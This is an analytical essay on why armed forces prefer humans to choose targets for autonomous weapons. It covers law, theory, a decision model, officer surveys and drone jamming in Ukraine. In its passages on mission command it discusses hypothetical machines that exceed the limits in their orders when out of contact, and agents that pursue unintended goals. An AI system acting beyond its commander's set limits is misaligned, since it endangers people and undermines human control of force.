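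The draft would still put the directive's review process into law, so that a defense secretary couldn't simply rewrite it. It would require that human operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or stop it, and take manual control if it failed. The weapon would have to send them adequate data and keep records of how it selected its targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

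Patriot in 2003 would have formally met several of these criteria. Operators supervised it, saw its data and could abort its missiles, but it still shot down two friendly aircraft. Hawley complained that officials considered an earlier rule requiring "positive human control" met if there was "a warm body at the system's control station." Collecting data on near misses looks more useful, because it might have made the close calls of 1991 harder to ignore. The draft's provisions for realistic testing also look more useful, but they would rely on the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

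The requirement to supervise and stop a weapon could matter most for offensive weapons. No one can supervise or stop a munition that searches for targets after losing its data link. A strict reading of the draft would rule out such a munition, while the directive allows officials to approve it after review. The draft's effect would depend largely on whether the Pentagon could meet the requirement with a timer or geographic boundary that ended the attack automatically.

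The House passed its own version of the defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. That version separately orders updates to the policy on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. Senators voted 50 to 46 to bring the Senate's bill to the floor, but the motion needed 60 votes and failed. In September POGO, a group that monitors government spending and conduct, wrote that the Senate might enter negotiations with the House using only the committee's text, though it could still debate the bill further first.

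The Senate provisions had not become law by mid-October, when Cooper and Burke (2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*) were still comparing the House's bill with the committee's. The bill would also let the Pentagon create a new command for robotic and autonomous weapons. On 30 November, the officials setting up that command told colleagues that the defense secretary could delegate his existing powers if Congress didn't pass the legislation, according to a memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

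## Why would an army want a tool that obeys rather than one that judges?

The Pentagon's directive and the Senate's draft both call for human judgement over the use of force, but officers had reasons to want it before any rule required it. Armed forces are large organisations that dislike surprises, and their officers have to answer for what their weapons do. Political scientists have built theories on both facts, though most were writing about soldiers rather than machines.

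### Surprises and supervision

Posen, in *The Sources of Military Doctrine*, compared France, Britain and Germany between the world wars, drawing partly on organisation theory, which treats uncertainty as the main obstacle to any large organisation doing its job. Posen has since argued that armed forces face an unusual amount of uncertainty. They are mostly at peace, so they can rarely test their methods realistically. In war, information arrives late or is false, and the enemy is trying to destroy them. They protect themselves against this uncertainty with doctrine, an agreed set of principles about how to fight, and with procedures that people practise until they can follow them under fire.

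A weapon that does exactly what it is ordered to do suits an army because planners can tell neighbouring units where it will be and what it will attack. Surprises can be deadly even when no autonomous weapons are involved. During the invasion of Sicily in 1943, for example, the US Navy shot down 23 transport aircraft carrying American paratroopers.

An army that wants obedient tools may accept a machine that operates without human control, as long as it follows fixed rules. People panic, tire and misread orders, so such a machine may be more predictable than a soldier. The desire for obedience therefore explains the cruise missile and the Phalanx gun better than a general attachment to human control does.

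Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, treats relations between elected leaders and the armed forces as a principal-agent problem. In his account, soldiers' obedience depends on whether they expect civilians to catch and punish misbehaviour. The military, as agent, can "work" or "shirk", and civilian leaders, as principal, decide how closely to monitor it. As the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* explains, the more resources monitoring takes, the less intrusive it is likely to be.

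Applying this theory to weapons needs care, because a machine doesn't want an easier life or a bigger budget and so has no motive to shirk. But it can still pursue something its owner didn't intend. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical supply robot that keeps following the platoon sergeant. The soldiers might think it had grown fond of the sergeant, when the real cause was a quirk in how its software weighted familiar data. The threat of a court martial can't deter a machine, so its owner can only watch it or leave it fewer choices, and remote control does both.

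### Who answers for a bad strike?

Under the law of command responsibility, commanders can be held responsible for breaches of the laws of war that they fail to prevent or repress. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which deals largely with Australian policy, applies this to an autonomous system that attacks outside the rules of engagement or the commander's intent. It also cites the rule that someone given a power cannot delegate it further without authority. Under that rule, an officer with permission to choose targets may not be free to leave that choice to software.

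According to *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), an essay from DKI APCSS, a US Defense Department institute in Hawaii, the law requires commanders to reasonably foresee what their weapons will do, but doesn't require the weapons to have intentions. AI may behave too unpredictably for commanders to do this. The essay also argues that AI could make it easier to hold people to account, because a machine can record the information it considered and the options it rejected far more completely than a person can remember them. But such a record mainly helps investigators, and an officer needs to know what the weapon will do before launching it.

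Some writers fear that machines' mistakes could harm people without anyone being to blame (NDU Press, 2020). Hepworth and colleagues disagree, because a chain of human decisions always leads to the use of a weapon. An officer has reason to be wary in either case, since the army has no answer for the victims' families if nobody is to blame, and otherwise the blame may fall on an officer who had no way to inspect the software. After the second Patriot shooting in 2003, an Army board blamed an officer for a launch that the officer hadn't meant to order, and recommended a reprimand.

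### Generals at the screen

If the difficulty of monitoring limits how closely superiors watch their subordinates, video that makes monitoring easier should lead them to do more of it. *Tactical Generals* (Singer, 2009) describes a four-star general who spent two hours watching Predator video of a compound, satisfied himself that it was a legitimate target, ordered the strike and then chose the size of the bomb. He thought the time was well spent because he would be accountable if the strike went wrong.

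A writer for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point saw something similar in Baghdad in 2006. A general surrounded by screens gave orders such as "Follow that second truck" to forces 20 miles away, while repeatedly asking a legal officer about hostile intent. One battalion commander told Singer that four generals had told him where to put his units during a battle.

Militaries were centralising control long before drones. Generals in England used the telegraph to send daily plans to the Crimea in the 1850s, and Nextgov (2017) argues that every improvement in information technology has brought more centralised control. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan added a political motive for tight control. Leaders feared that civilian casualties would create more insurgents and weaken support at home, so they imposed strict rules of engagement, according to Breaking Defense (2017).

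Remote control lets a drone's crew pass a decision up the chain of command while the weapon is in the air. When an autonomous weapon is out of contact, nobody has that option. Senior commanders may object to this more than the crew does.

This kind of control also causes problems. During a battle in Afghanistan in 2002, commanders watched live video of al-Qaeda fighters crossing a mountain and took them for Americans, because they had planned for Americans to be there. An Air Force officer told Singer about information that could have saved lives but sat in somebody's email queue for six hours. Singer collected striking stories, so we can't tell from them how often generals interfered. But most of the complaints came from officers below them, which shows that the supposed military preference for control isn't evenly shared.

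### A model of the choice

An invented model can show when a commander who cares only about results would want a person to choose the target. Suppose a correct strike has value V and a wrong one does harm L. The machine chooses correctly with probability p, and a remote operator does so with probability q. The operator's data link works with probability c, and if it fails there is no strike.

On average, an autonomous strike is worth pV − (1 − p)L. A remotely controlled one is worth c[qV − (1 − q)L], because it happens only if the link holds. Autonomy is better when the first figure is larger.

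Let V be 1, and let the machine be right 95 per cent of the time and the operator 98 per cent.

| Cost of a wrong strike (L) | Value of an autonomous strike | Value of an operator's strike if the link holds | Autonomy wins when the link's chance of holding is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.88 | below about 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.78 | below about 0.58 |
| 20 | −0.05 | 0.58 | never |

The less accurate machine is worth launching only if p is greater than L/(V + L), which is about 91 per cent when L is 10 and just over 95 per cent when L is 20. At L = 10, the commander should accept this machine if the link fails more than about 42 per cent of the time. At L = 20, it does more harm than good, so even a commander with no link should not launch it.

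L may also look larger to the officer than to the country. If a wrong strike is a loss of 10 for the country but feels like 20 to the officer, whose career it would ruin, the officer will refuse a machine that the country would want used whenever the link is poor. This is a principal-agent problem between the officer and the country, and it arises even when the machine works exactly as designed.

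The model can also quantify predictability. Suppose the machine's accuracy could be as low as 85 per cent in some conditions. If L is 10, a strike in those conditions is worth −0.65. A commander who must avoid the worst case will refuse the machine, even if its average accuracy is still 95 per cent.

Even a commander who cares only about average results should want predictability. Suppose a machine is always right on two-thirds of missions and right 85 per cent of the time on the rest, so it is 95 per cent accurate overall. If a correct strike scores 1, a mistaken one −10 and holding fire 0, launching on every mission gives an average score of 0.45. If the commander can recognise the bad conditions and hold fire, the average rises to about 0.67 per mission, with no change in the machine's accuracy.

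The model assigns no loss to holding fire, which is reasonable when the target is a supply truck but not when it is a missile approaching a ship. If letting the target go carries a loss of 1, autonomy does better even at L = 20 when the link holds less than about 60 per cent of the time.

The results also depend on the operator being more accurate than the machine. If the machine is at least as accurate and is worth launching, it is the better choice however good the link is. An officer who still wanted an operator would need another reason, such as a belief that a person ought to make the decision. Surveys of officers have tried to find out how common that belief is. As for the link, Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises American forces to assume from now on that most operations will take place with poor connectivity or none.

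### Prediction and judgement

In the model, p and q measure how well the machine and the operator can identify a target, while V and L measure how much the result matters. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, build their argument on this difference between prediction, which they define as filling in missing information, and judgement, which they define as deciding what is valuable. They argue that machine learning makes prediction easier and so increases the demand for judgement, much as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter.

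People can automate a decision if they can settle the judgement in advance. A commander then decides once, and machines apply the decision to thousands of cases. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect this to work best where data are plentiful and goals are clear, as in logistics. They list targeting errors as a typical danger where goals are clear but data are sparse. Where data are sparse and the judgement is difficult, as in strategy and command, they expect people to keep the advantage.

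A supply truck can move between these categories within a minute. On an empty road, an officer can fix V and L before launch. If the truck then stops beside a clinic, L rises sharply. A person watching the video will notice, but a munition with a fixed value for L won't account for the change unless somebody planned for clinics beforehand. An army that wants its machines to obey may therefore have good reason to want judgement from the people directing them. Goldfarb and Lindsay think that even junior soldiers will need more judgement.

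Their account dates from a time when AI mostly meant software that classified and forecast, though *The More Dismal Science* (Lindsay, 2024) repeats the claim that military AI makes people more important. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, weaken the distinction. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (Davidovic, 2026) considers AI agents built on these models, which plan and carry out tasks in several steps. A commander might tell an agent that a hostage is on one of several trucks and ask it to find out which. The agent could decide which sensors to use, how to treat conflicting reports and when it had enough evidence, without anyone having programmed those choices in advance.

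Davidovic argues that this initiative and interpretation make agents attractive to armed forces but also leave the human supervisor little real judgement to exercise, and concludes that some of these agents are unfit for lethal operations now and for the foreseeable future. The argument is based mainly on how agents work, and Davidovic acknowledges that it is unclear how far armed forces have got with them. Still, the Pentagon wants at least some of this ability. In January 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize for software that lets people direct autonomous vehicles in plain language, by stating the effects and limits they want. Such software could leave the choice of target with a person, but it would have to interpret what that person meant.

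### Why trust a lieutenant and not a machine?

Mission command seems to contradict all this. The Prussian army developed the idea some 150 years ago, and it is now NATO's main philosophy of command. Commanders who follow it expect subordinates to use their initiative, sometimes by departing from the plan. An army that values initiative in junior officers might be expected to value it in machines too.

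Armies give lieutenants this freedom only after long preparation. Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, trace the freedom to shared education. Officers study the same battles, play the same map exercises and rehearse missions together, so they can understand a great deal from a short order. Benjamin Jensen, who teaches at the Marine Corps University, had earlier called mission command "a management of trust" and asked whether it could be reconciled with handing choices to algorithms, according to C4ISRNET's *One key to artificial intelligence on the battlefield* (2019). By 2025 he and Kwon, an Army general, thought a soldier could state an intent to a swarm of machines if both had enough reference points in common. To supply those reference points, the Army would have to record its exercises as data. Jensen and Kwon illustrate this proposal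 with a fictional battle in 2028 and report no trial of it.

The threat of losing a command or going to prison can also deter a lieutenant from abusing the freedom. An army can withdraw or retrain a machine after an error, which may prevent the next one but doesn't deter the first. Unlike discipline, retraining can correct every copy at once. But faulty software could also do more damage than a reckless lieutenant, who endangers one platoon, because it could make the same mistake in every vehicle that runs it.

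The ability to explain a decision distinguishes soldiers from machines less than it first appears. A superior can ask a lieutenant why the platoon left the road, and use the answer to decide whether to trust the lieutenant again. But people under fire misremember and make excuses, and DKI APCSS points out that human decisions under stress have always been opaque. A machine's log may be a better record of what it sensed, even if it is harder to predict from the log what the machine would do next time.

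Hepworth and colleagues cite an earlier assessment by Bunker, which found that two principles of mission command, competence and risk acceptance, can apply to machines. Shared understanding, the commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative apply in part, depending on the situation. Mutual trust doesn't apply, because a commander can have confidence in a machine but the machine cannot trust the commander. This may matter less than it seems, because subordinates need to trust their superiors partly so that they will take risks without fearing blame for an honest mistake, and a robot doesn't need that reassurance.

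*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, raises the more technical objection that present systems cannot accurately interpret intent or weigh the moral consequences of an action. Better models would remove that obstacle, but they would not make a machine afraid of punishment.

Hepworth and colleagues would nevertheless replace the usual demand for "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command". They illustrate this with a fictional robot ambulance carrying an unconscious soldier. The commander orders it to put concealment before speed, and to send a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The robot tries to report this, but the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour without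 waiting for an answer. The commander approves afterwards, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

A human driver who did this would probably earn praise. But the robot exceeded a limit in its orders while nobody could reach it, and the story is written so that the decision turns out well. Initiative was also the safer choice here, because waiting might have killed the patient and a longer route risked much less. A munition that widened its search area for similar reasons might kill people its commander never meant to endanger. An army could therefore consistently want initiative from the ambulance and strict obedience from the munition.

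Armies also practise mission command less than their doctrine calls for. Mark Milley, then the US Army's chief of staff, criticised leaders in 2017 for using technology to micromanage their troops. According to research described on Air University's *Mission Command* page, senior leaders with live data feel compelled to step in when a subordinate departs even slightly from what they expected. The difference in how much armies trust soldiers and machines is therefore smaller in practice than in doctrine.

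### The case for beliefs and identity

In their 2025 book *The Hand Behind Unmanned*, Schneider and MacDonald explain the American arsenal differently. At a launch event at the Hoover Institution, Schneider said the most important reason the armed forces buy some technologies over others is service identity, a service's shared idea of what it is for and which skills it honours. Two beliefs come next in importance: that new technology brings sudden revolutions in warfare, which reward whoever adopts it first, and that the American public will not support a war in which many Americans die.

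The two beliefs spread in different ways. Andrew Marshall, who ran a small Pentagon office that studied long-term competition, taught the idea of military revolutions to officers and academics who later held influential posts. Officers who had fought in Vietnam brought home the belief about casualties, and MacDonald thinks it lasted better because it came from experience. The belief about casualties was not entirely accurate. According to the Hoover Institution's summary of the event, Schneider learned it as a young Air Force officer and later found research suggesting that Americans stop tolerating casualties mainly when they doubt the cause or expect to lose.

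After the attacks of 11 September 2001, remotely controlled drones suited the wars that followed and the concern about casualties. They kept pilots out of danger, watched targets for hours and helped commanders enforce tight rules of engagement. In the Hoover Institution's podcast based on the book, MacDonald says that these aircraft "sacrificed firepower for control and precision". Long-range missiles, which Marshall's followers wanted, lost out. On this account, remote control came with the aircraft that suited a particular war, and nobody had to choose an obedient machine over one that judges.

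Like Ehrhard's history, the book doesn't blame jealous pilots. Fighter pilots led the Air Force's purchases of drones. One of them, General John Jumper, had been closely involved when an American fighter was shot down over Bosnia and the military had to mount a difficult rescue. Schneider complains that the Air Force prefers uncrewed aircraft that copy what its crewed fighters do.

Reviewers have questioned how much the theory explains. Wes Hutto, reviewing Schneider and MacDonald's book for an Air University journal, finds the causal process somewhat ambiguous. The book mainly credits people who champion a technology, but which of them succeed seems to depend on wars. Carl Rhodes, who reviewed the book for the Australian Army's research centre, wanted more on the practical demand for drones' capabilities, such as Predator's long flights.

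The most damaging objection is Robert Coventry's, in the CIA journal Studies in Intelligence (2026), that the book barely covers the CIA, which helped pioneer Predator. The CIA is not an armed service and has no fighter pilots' culture to protect, yet it also used remotely controlled drones. Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, says in the podcast that the agency turned to drones because Pakistan objected to American aircraft and troops. This suggests that service identity isn't necessary to explain the choice, though a wish to avoid political risk may be.

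The Army and the Air Force disagreed about who should fly their drones, but both left the choice of target to a person. Identity may therefore explain how the services flew their drones better than it explains who decides to fire. The theories about uncertainty and accountability better explain why a person makes that decision, although Predator and Reaper are a weak test of them, because no machine of the time could have done the crew's job. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who set up the Pentagon's AI centre, says in the podcast that some of the early reluctance over drones arose "just because the technology was not ready yet".

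## Was it a preference, or were the machines not good enough?

If people still choose the targets because the technology was immature, armed forces should have adopted autonomous weapons once they worked, whereas if armed forces prefer human control for its own sake, they should have shelved even the weapons that worked. Another possible explanation is that remote control worked well enough, because for two decades Western forces mostly fought enemies who could do little against their drones or satellite links. In that case, remote control should dominate where drones can fly safely and their links are secure, and autonomy should spread elsewhere.

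Data links work badly under water, which allows a rough test. Navies accepted homing torpedoes and the Captor mine, as the circumstance explanation predicts. But at the Hoover Institution event, Schneider said that underwater drones need full autonomy because of those poor links, and thought this had made the US Navy reluctant to invest in them, which looks more like a preference.

The two explanations also overlap, because distrust of a poor machine is a preference that a better machine would change. Telling them apart requires a machine that identifies targets at least as well as a person, and few such machines have existed.

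### Eight cases

Even a well-documented reason can be hard to interpret. In 2009 the general who had run the US Air Force's drone programme presented a plan for one pilot to fly four drones by 2012. Under the plan, fifty round-the-clock patrols would eventually need about 150 pilots instead of 570. The project did not succeed. Colonel Jim Cluff, who commanded the Air Force's main drone wing, explained why in Defense One's *US Drone Pilots Are As Skeptical of Autonomy As Are Stephen Hawking*. One pilot could monitor several drones while they circled, but a drone that had to follow a target or fire needed its own pilot. The Air Force had to keep enough pilots available for those moments, so sharing pilots between drones saved nothing.

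Cluff blamed the technology, while Scharre, writing in the same year, blamed the habit of assigning one person to each aircraft. Both may be partly right. Suppose each of four drones needs a pilot's full attention a tenth of the time, independently of the others. Two or more would then need it at once only about 5 per cent of the time, and a small pool of reserve pilots could cover most of those moments. But if all four were supporting the same battle, they might all need full attention at once.

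The table compares this project with seven cases from earlier sections. It leaves out SWORDS and the Uran-9 because neither had an autonomous firing mode to accept or reject.

| Weapon or project | Did the autonomous function work? | Did armed forces adopt it? | Documented reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk anti-ship missile | Partly: 12 per cent hit the intended ship in one simulation | Yes, until 1994 | The Soviet threat faded; old targeting data led to wrong hits |
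| LOCAAS | Yes, in a few staged tests | No | Money and doubts about the technology; fear of wrong targets, in a later account |
| Harpy | Yes, against radars | Yes, though use of the autonomous mode is unclear | It spares aircrews a dangerous job |
| CBU-105 | Yes | Yes | It worked well against groups of armoured vehicles |
| Phalanx and Aegis | Yes | Yes, with limits on automatic fire | People may have too little time to react |
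| Super aEgis II | Reportedly, but it could not tell soldiers from civilians | Buyers took the gun but not its autonomous mode | Fear of mistakes, according to the maker |
| X-47B | It landed itself; the landings did not test target selection | No, the Navy bought a tanker | Money and disagreement about the aircraft's role |
| One pilot for four drones | Only while the drones circled | No | A busy drone needed its own pilot |

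The Harpy, the CBU-105 and the ships' defences fit the technology explanation, because armed forces bought machines that worked. The Super aEgis II is the only clear case of buyers leaving an autonomous mode unused, though the gun also lacked an ability any human guard has. LOCAAS may be a second case, if Work's account is right. A preference for human control by itself therefore explains at most two of the eight cases.

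Schneider and MacDonald call service identities "far more powerful than any capacity-based reasoning", meaning reasoning about what a service can afford or build. Their best evidence is the X-47B, the Navy's carrier strike drone. At the book launch, MacDonald attributed its failure to the Navy's strong identity and to the lack of a champion inside the service. But a service can dislike an aircraft for having no cockpit, whether a person or a machine chooses the targets, so this case is weak evidence about attitudes to machine judgement.

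Aegis does not fit the technology explanation well. It can fire by itself, but in peacetime ships normally set it to require an operator's permission. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a paper by a US Navy commander, describes this practice and opens with an invented attack near a Chinese-held reef, in which a destroyer has less than five seconds to react and is lost. Montgomery thinks crews no longer have the time they need to give permission. But an accidental launch near the reef could look like an attack on China, and the Navy has to consider that too. It keeps a working automatic mode switched off because of the circumstances, and can switch it on in wartime.

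Circumstances could explain the timing of several changes. The anti-ship Tomahawk and the original Brimstone suited a war against a large conventional enemy, and Britain gave Brimstone's crews more control when it fought in Afghanistan. Ukraine is harder to explain this way. In an earlier report on that war, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) found that people still piloted most drones on both sides, although the skies were unsafe for both.

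Eight cases can't show how often each explanation holds. The table includes only programmes that somebody wrote about, and a cancelled programme often leaves no record beyond a line in a budget. Officials may also find it easier to record a funding shortfall than to admit that officers didn't trust the weapon, so the documents may understate distrust.

### Troops who call in air strikes

Surveys can reveal attitudes that programme records leave out. In 2014 and early 2015, Macdonald and Schneider surveyed about 450 American controllers, who direct air strikes from the ground, and observers, who help them. They describe the survey in *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* (2018). It used a snowball sample, in which respondents lead researchers to further respondents, so it doesn't represent all such troops.

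When the enemy was close and the risk of hitting friendly troops was high, almost 90 per cent of respondents preferred a crewed aircraft to a drone. Nine officers and researchers, several of them senior drone pilots, quote this figure in their rebuttal, *Trust, Troops, and Reapers* (Anderson, Blair and colleagues, 2018).

A person flies a Predator and fires its missiles, so the survey's respondents were choosing between a pilot overhead and a pilot far away. Their answers show distrust of remote control, although people often cite them as evidence that troops distrust machines. The survey leaves open whether they would have liked an autonomous aircraft any better or worse.

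Anderson and colleagues compare the answers with what controllers did. In the battle for Sirte in Libya, more than 70 per cent of Reaper strikes were "danger-close", near enough to friendly troops to risk injuring them, and some were within 25 metres. Ground commanders must explicitly accept the risk of a danger-close strike, so they were willing to rely on drones when their own lives were at stake. Around Manbij in Syria, Predators and Reapers fired more than 300 missiles and carried out about 40 per cent of the coalition's strikes.

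However, controllers who were willing to use drones did not necessarily prefer them. Drones carried a smaller missile than most fighters did, which made them the better choice for strikes near friendly troops, whatever the controller felt about their pilots. In 2015 drones flew a third of the Air Force's sorties in the region but made only about 7 per cent of its strikes, so its other aircraft made over six times as many strikes per sortie. Anderson and colleagues explain that drones often found targets and passed them to fighters, and that fighters suited fast-moving battles in open country. The figures would also fit controllers who preferred fighters when they had a choice.

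The sample has other problems. Observers aren't certified to direct an air strike, and about half of the Marine Corps' controllers are aircrew from crewed aircraft, who may favour crewed aircraft. The drone pilots have an interest in favouring drones.

Experience with drones made surprisingly little difference. Askonas and Howard suggested in War on the Rocks that the controllers might have had little contact with drones, so Macdonald and Schneider checked whether experience affected their preferences. Neither directing an armed drone in combat nor using drones for an above-average share of strikes made a statistically significant difference. The share who preferred drones or had no preference was twice as high among people who had talked more with drone crews, but this difference wasn't statistically significant either (p = 0.11). The survey can't rule out an effect of experience, because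 the average respondent had used drones for only 20 per cent of strikes.

In a reply on the CNAS website (2018), Scharre argued that better equipment would help more. He wrote that drone pilots see the ground as if through a drinking straw, and that drones with a wider view would answer many of the troops' concerns. If he is right, much of the distrust came from the cameras' narrow view.

### Officers and cadets asked about autonomy

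Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, tested how a machine's autonomy affects officers' trust in it. In October 2023, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges read invented cases in which the Army used a new AI technology in a large war. Each case combined nine features, such as the machine's accuracy, its degree of autonomy and the number of civilians killed. The features varied at random, so Lushenko could estimate the effect of each one separately. Officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to run from 0 to 1.

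Full autonomy lowered trust by 0.09, or a little over a third of one step on the original scale, compared with control shared between a person and the machine. The highest level of civilian deaths lowered trust by 0.31 compared with two deaths or fewer, and the highest accuracy raised it by 0.11 compared with moderate accuracy. International regulation raised trust by 0.09 compared with no international regulation.

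The 0.09 is the best available evidence that officers prefer human control for its own sake. The features varied independently, so neither lower stated accuracy nor more stated deaths can explain it. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Another wanted accuracy above 95 per cent from any strike system that left no person to hold accountable. But officers may also have doubted that a fully autonomous machine would be as accurate as the case stated, in which case part of the 0.09 reflects doubts about the technology.

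The officers also trusted manually operated AI less than AI with shared control, so they didn't simply want as much human control as possible. This is consistent with armed forces that accept self-steering missiles but want people to pick the targets, and is hard to reconcile with a general preference for remote control.

Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* reports a small sample of nearly 100 officers, chosen for convenience, who gave more than 800 ratings. A month later Lushenko ran the experiment with nearly 500 American reserve officer cadets. The cadets trusted the technology more than the senior officers did, and were more willing to accept a less accurate machine, particularly if it helped the mission greatly. If those attitudes last, the next generation of commanders will be more accepting of the technology. But Lushenko also cites research in which people's high initial trust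 in AI fell as they saw it make errors.

Australian cadets distinguished more sharply between remotely controlled and autonomous robots. *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Galliott and Wyatt, 2020) reports an early 2019 survey that asked more than 800 trainee officers whether they would deploy in a combat team with robots. Only 3.3 per cent were unwilling when a human operator controlled every function, and about 6 per cent were unwilling when the robot could perform some preprogrammed functions under human control. When the robot could make preprogrammed decisions to use force within set areas, the share willing to deploy fell to 51.7 per cent.

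Weighted by group size, Galliott and Wyatt's figures show that about 47 per cent of trainees were unwilling to deploy with a fully autonomous robot. The shares were 41.9 per cent in the Navy, 48.2 per cent in the Army and 50 per cent in the Air Force. These figures don't support Galliott and Wyatt's statement that a majority would refuse. Many of the other trainees were undecided, and 13.2 per cent were fully willing.

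When the trainees also rated possible risks, about 86 per cent called inaccurate targeting important, compared with 75.5 per cent for loss of human control and 59.4 per cent for problems of accountability. They seem to have worried more about whether the machine would work than about who would take the blame, though officers who could lose a command might answer differently.

Some of the opposition came from the wording. Galliott and Wyatt point out that the milder descriptions could apply to equipment the Australian military already uses, such as remote-controlled gun turrets. They doubt that the trainees who objected would refuse to serve with such equipment.

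### Following a machine's advice

People's opinions about a hypothetical weapon may not predict how they respond to a machine's recommendation in practice. Automation bias is following a machine's wrong advice, and algorithm aversion is rejecting its good advice. A military can make both mistakes. The US Army trusted its computers too much before the Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003, whereas the crew of the USS *Vincennes* ignored correct data from their ship's computers.

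*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. The cadets had up to ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Some advisers were described as extensively tested and trained, others as still in testing. The paper compares the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries, who did the same task in 2022.

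Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, compared with 9 per cent for civilians. The estimates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent when counting only trials where the advice was wrong and adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser (8.5 per cent) as for one still in testing (4.6 per cent). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference. This is strong evidence against an instinctive dislike of machines, at least when the machine only gives advice.

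The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to trust. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent, and conclude that military training had not reduced aversion. But they count keeping an initial answer as rejecting the advice, and their total of 516 cadet trials is close to the 524 expected if they included every easy round with AI advice. The 44.4 per cent therefore probably includes many cadets who had already answered correctly.

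The comparison also does not prove that military training made the cadets more careful. They scored 77 per cent when practising, against 52 per cent for the civilians, and they took the test three years later, when people knew more about AI. The civilians came from an earlier nine-country survey, in which people who knew a little about AI were the most prone to rely on it too much, so some experience can make judgement worse before more experience improves it.

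### How much the preference can explain

People who say they distrust autonomy may still use it. Lushenko (2023) warns in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers can approve AI weapons they don't trust. Commanders have also adopted AI tools that recommend targets. Kahn and colleagues recount that 20 people in an American army corps used one such tool, the Maven Smart System, to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. US Central Command reportedly used Maven extensively in the 2026 war against Iran.

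These tools leave the formal decision with a commander, so their spread is consistent with militaries wanting people to choose targets. But it also suggests that officers will accept a lot of machine judgement if a person approves the result. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) warns that reliance on commercial AI could weaken the armed forces' ability to tell fact from fiction, which is a worry about trusting AI too much.

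Officers also disagree among themselves. A drone operator at a Nevada base, whom the military made available to reporters, told Defense One that "as the pilot, I want to have control over what's happening with my aircraft". *Autonomous Functions of Unmanned Aircraft with Artificial Intelligence* (Hetherington 2021), written by an Air Force major, recommends giving priority to fully autonomous munitions and to aircraft that a person supervises.

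The evidence supports a real but modest preference for having a person choose the target. Even a slight preference can keep the operator in place when machine and operator perform about equally well. In the earlier model of a commander's choice, where a correct strike gains 1 and a wrong one loses 10, a machine as accurate as the operator (98 per cent) would be worth 0.78 per strike. The operator would be worth the same with a perfect link, but only 0.47 if the link held 60 per cent of the time. To keep the operator then, the commander would have to value human choice at about a third of a successful strike. No survey has measured whether officers value it that highly, because none has included a choice between an accurate machine and an operator whose link often fails.

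## Have jamming and mass drone warfare changed the choice?

Both armies in Ukraine face the choice that those surveys left out, because they rely on small drones and jam each other's radio links. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, estimates that drones carry out about 80 per cent of strike missions on each side. If people choose the targets only because remote control has worked well enough, machines should have taken over that job in Ukraine, but mostly they haven't.

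Using drones in large numbers didn't require machines to choose targets either. In October 2025 Russia sent about 5,300 Shahed-type drones against Ukrainian cities, along with 222 cruise and ballistic missiles. Most Shaheds fly to coordinates someone entered before launch, so they are more like cheap cruise missiles than weapons that find their own targets.

### How a small drone loses its pilot

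A first-person-view (FPV) drone is usually a small quadcopter with an explosive charge and a camera in its nose. The pilot wears goggles that show the camera's view and flies the drone into the target. One radio link carries commands to the drone and another carries video back.

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that link the pilot to the drone. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance, so as the drone approaches a vehicle that carries a jammer, the noise grows quickly while the pilot's signal fades. Suppose the pilot is five kilometres from the target, the jammer has ten times the pilot's transmitting power, and the link can tolerate noise 1,000 times as strong as the pilot's signal. The link then fails about 500 metres from the jammer, which is 18 seconds away for a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour. The drone may still hit a parked truck, but a truck moving at 40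 kilometres an hour will travel 200 metres in that time.

The ground can also block the link, as it does for ground robots. By the same line-of-sight rule, the pilot's range falls from about 47 kilometres when the drone is at 100 metres to about 10 kilometres when it is at one metre. The pilot therefore often loses the picture as the drone dives, when it is most needed.

Watling and Reynolds, of the British defence institute RUSI, estimated in February 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets. Jamming was only one reason, along with weather, faulty parts and inexperienced pilots.

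### Keeping the pilot on a cable

The simplest remedy is to replace the radio with optical fibre. The drone unspools a fibre as thin as fishing line behind it, and commands and video travel along the fibre as light. A jammer can't interfere with that signal, and the drone emits no radio waves for detectors to pick up. The pilot keeps a sharp picture until impact, even when the drone is behind a hill, and can land it beside a road to wait for a truck. In the winter of 2024–25 Russian units used fibre-optic drones against the road that supplied Ukrainian troops in Russia's Kursk region. Both armies now use them routinely.

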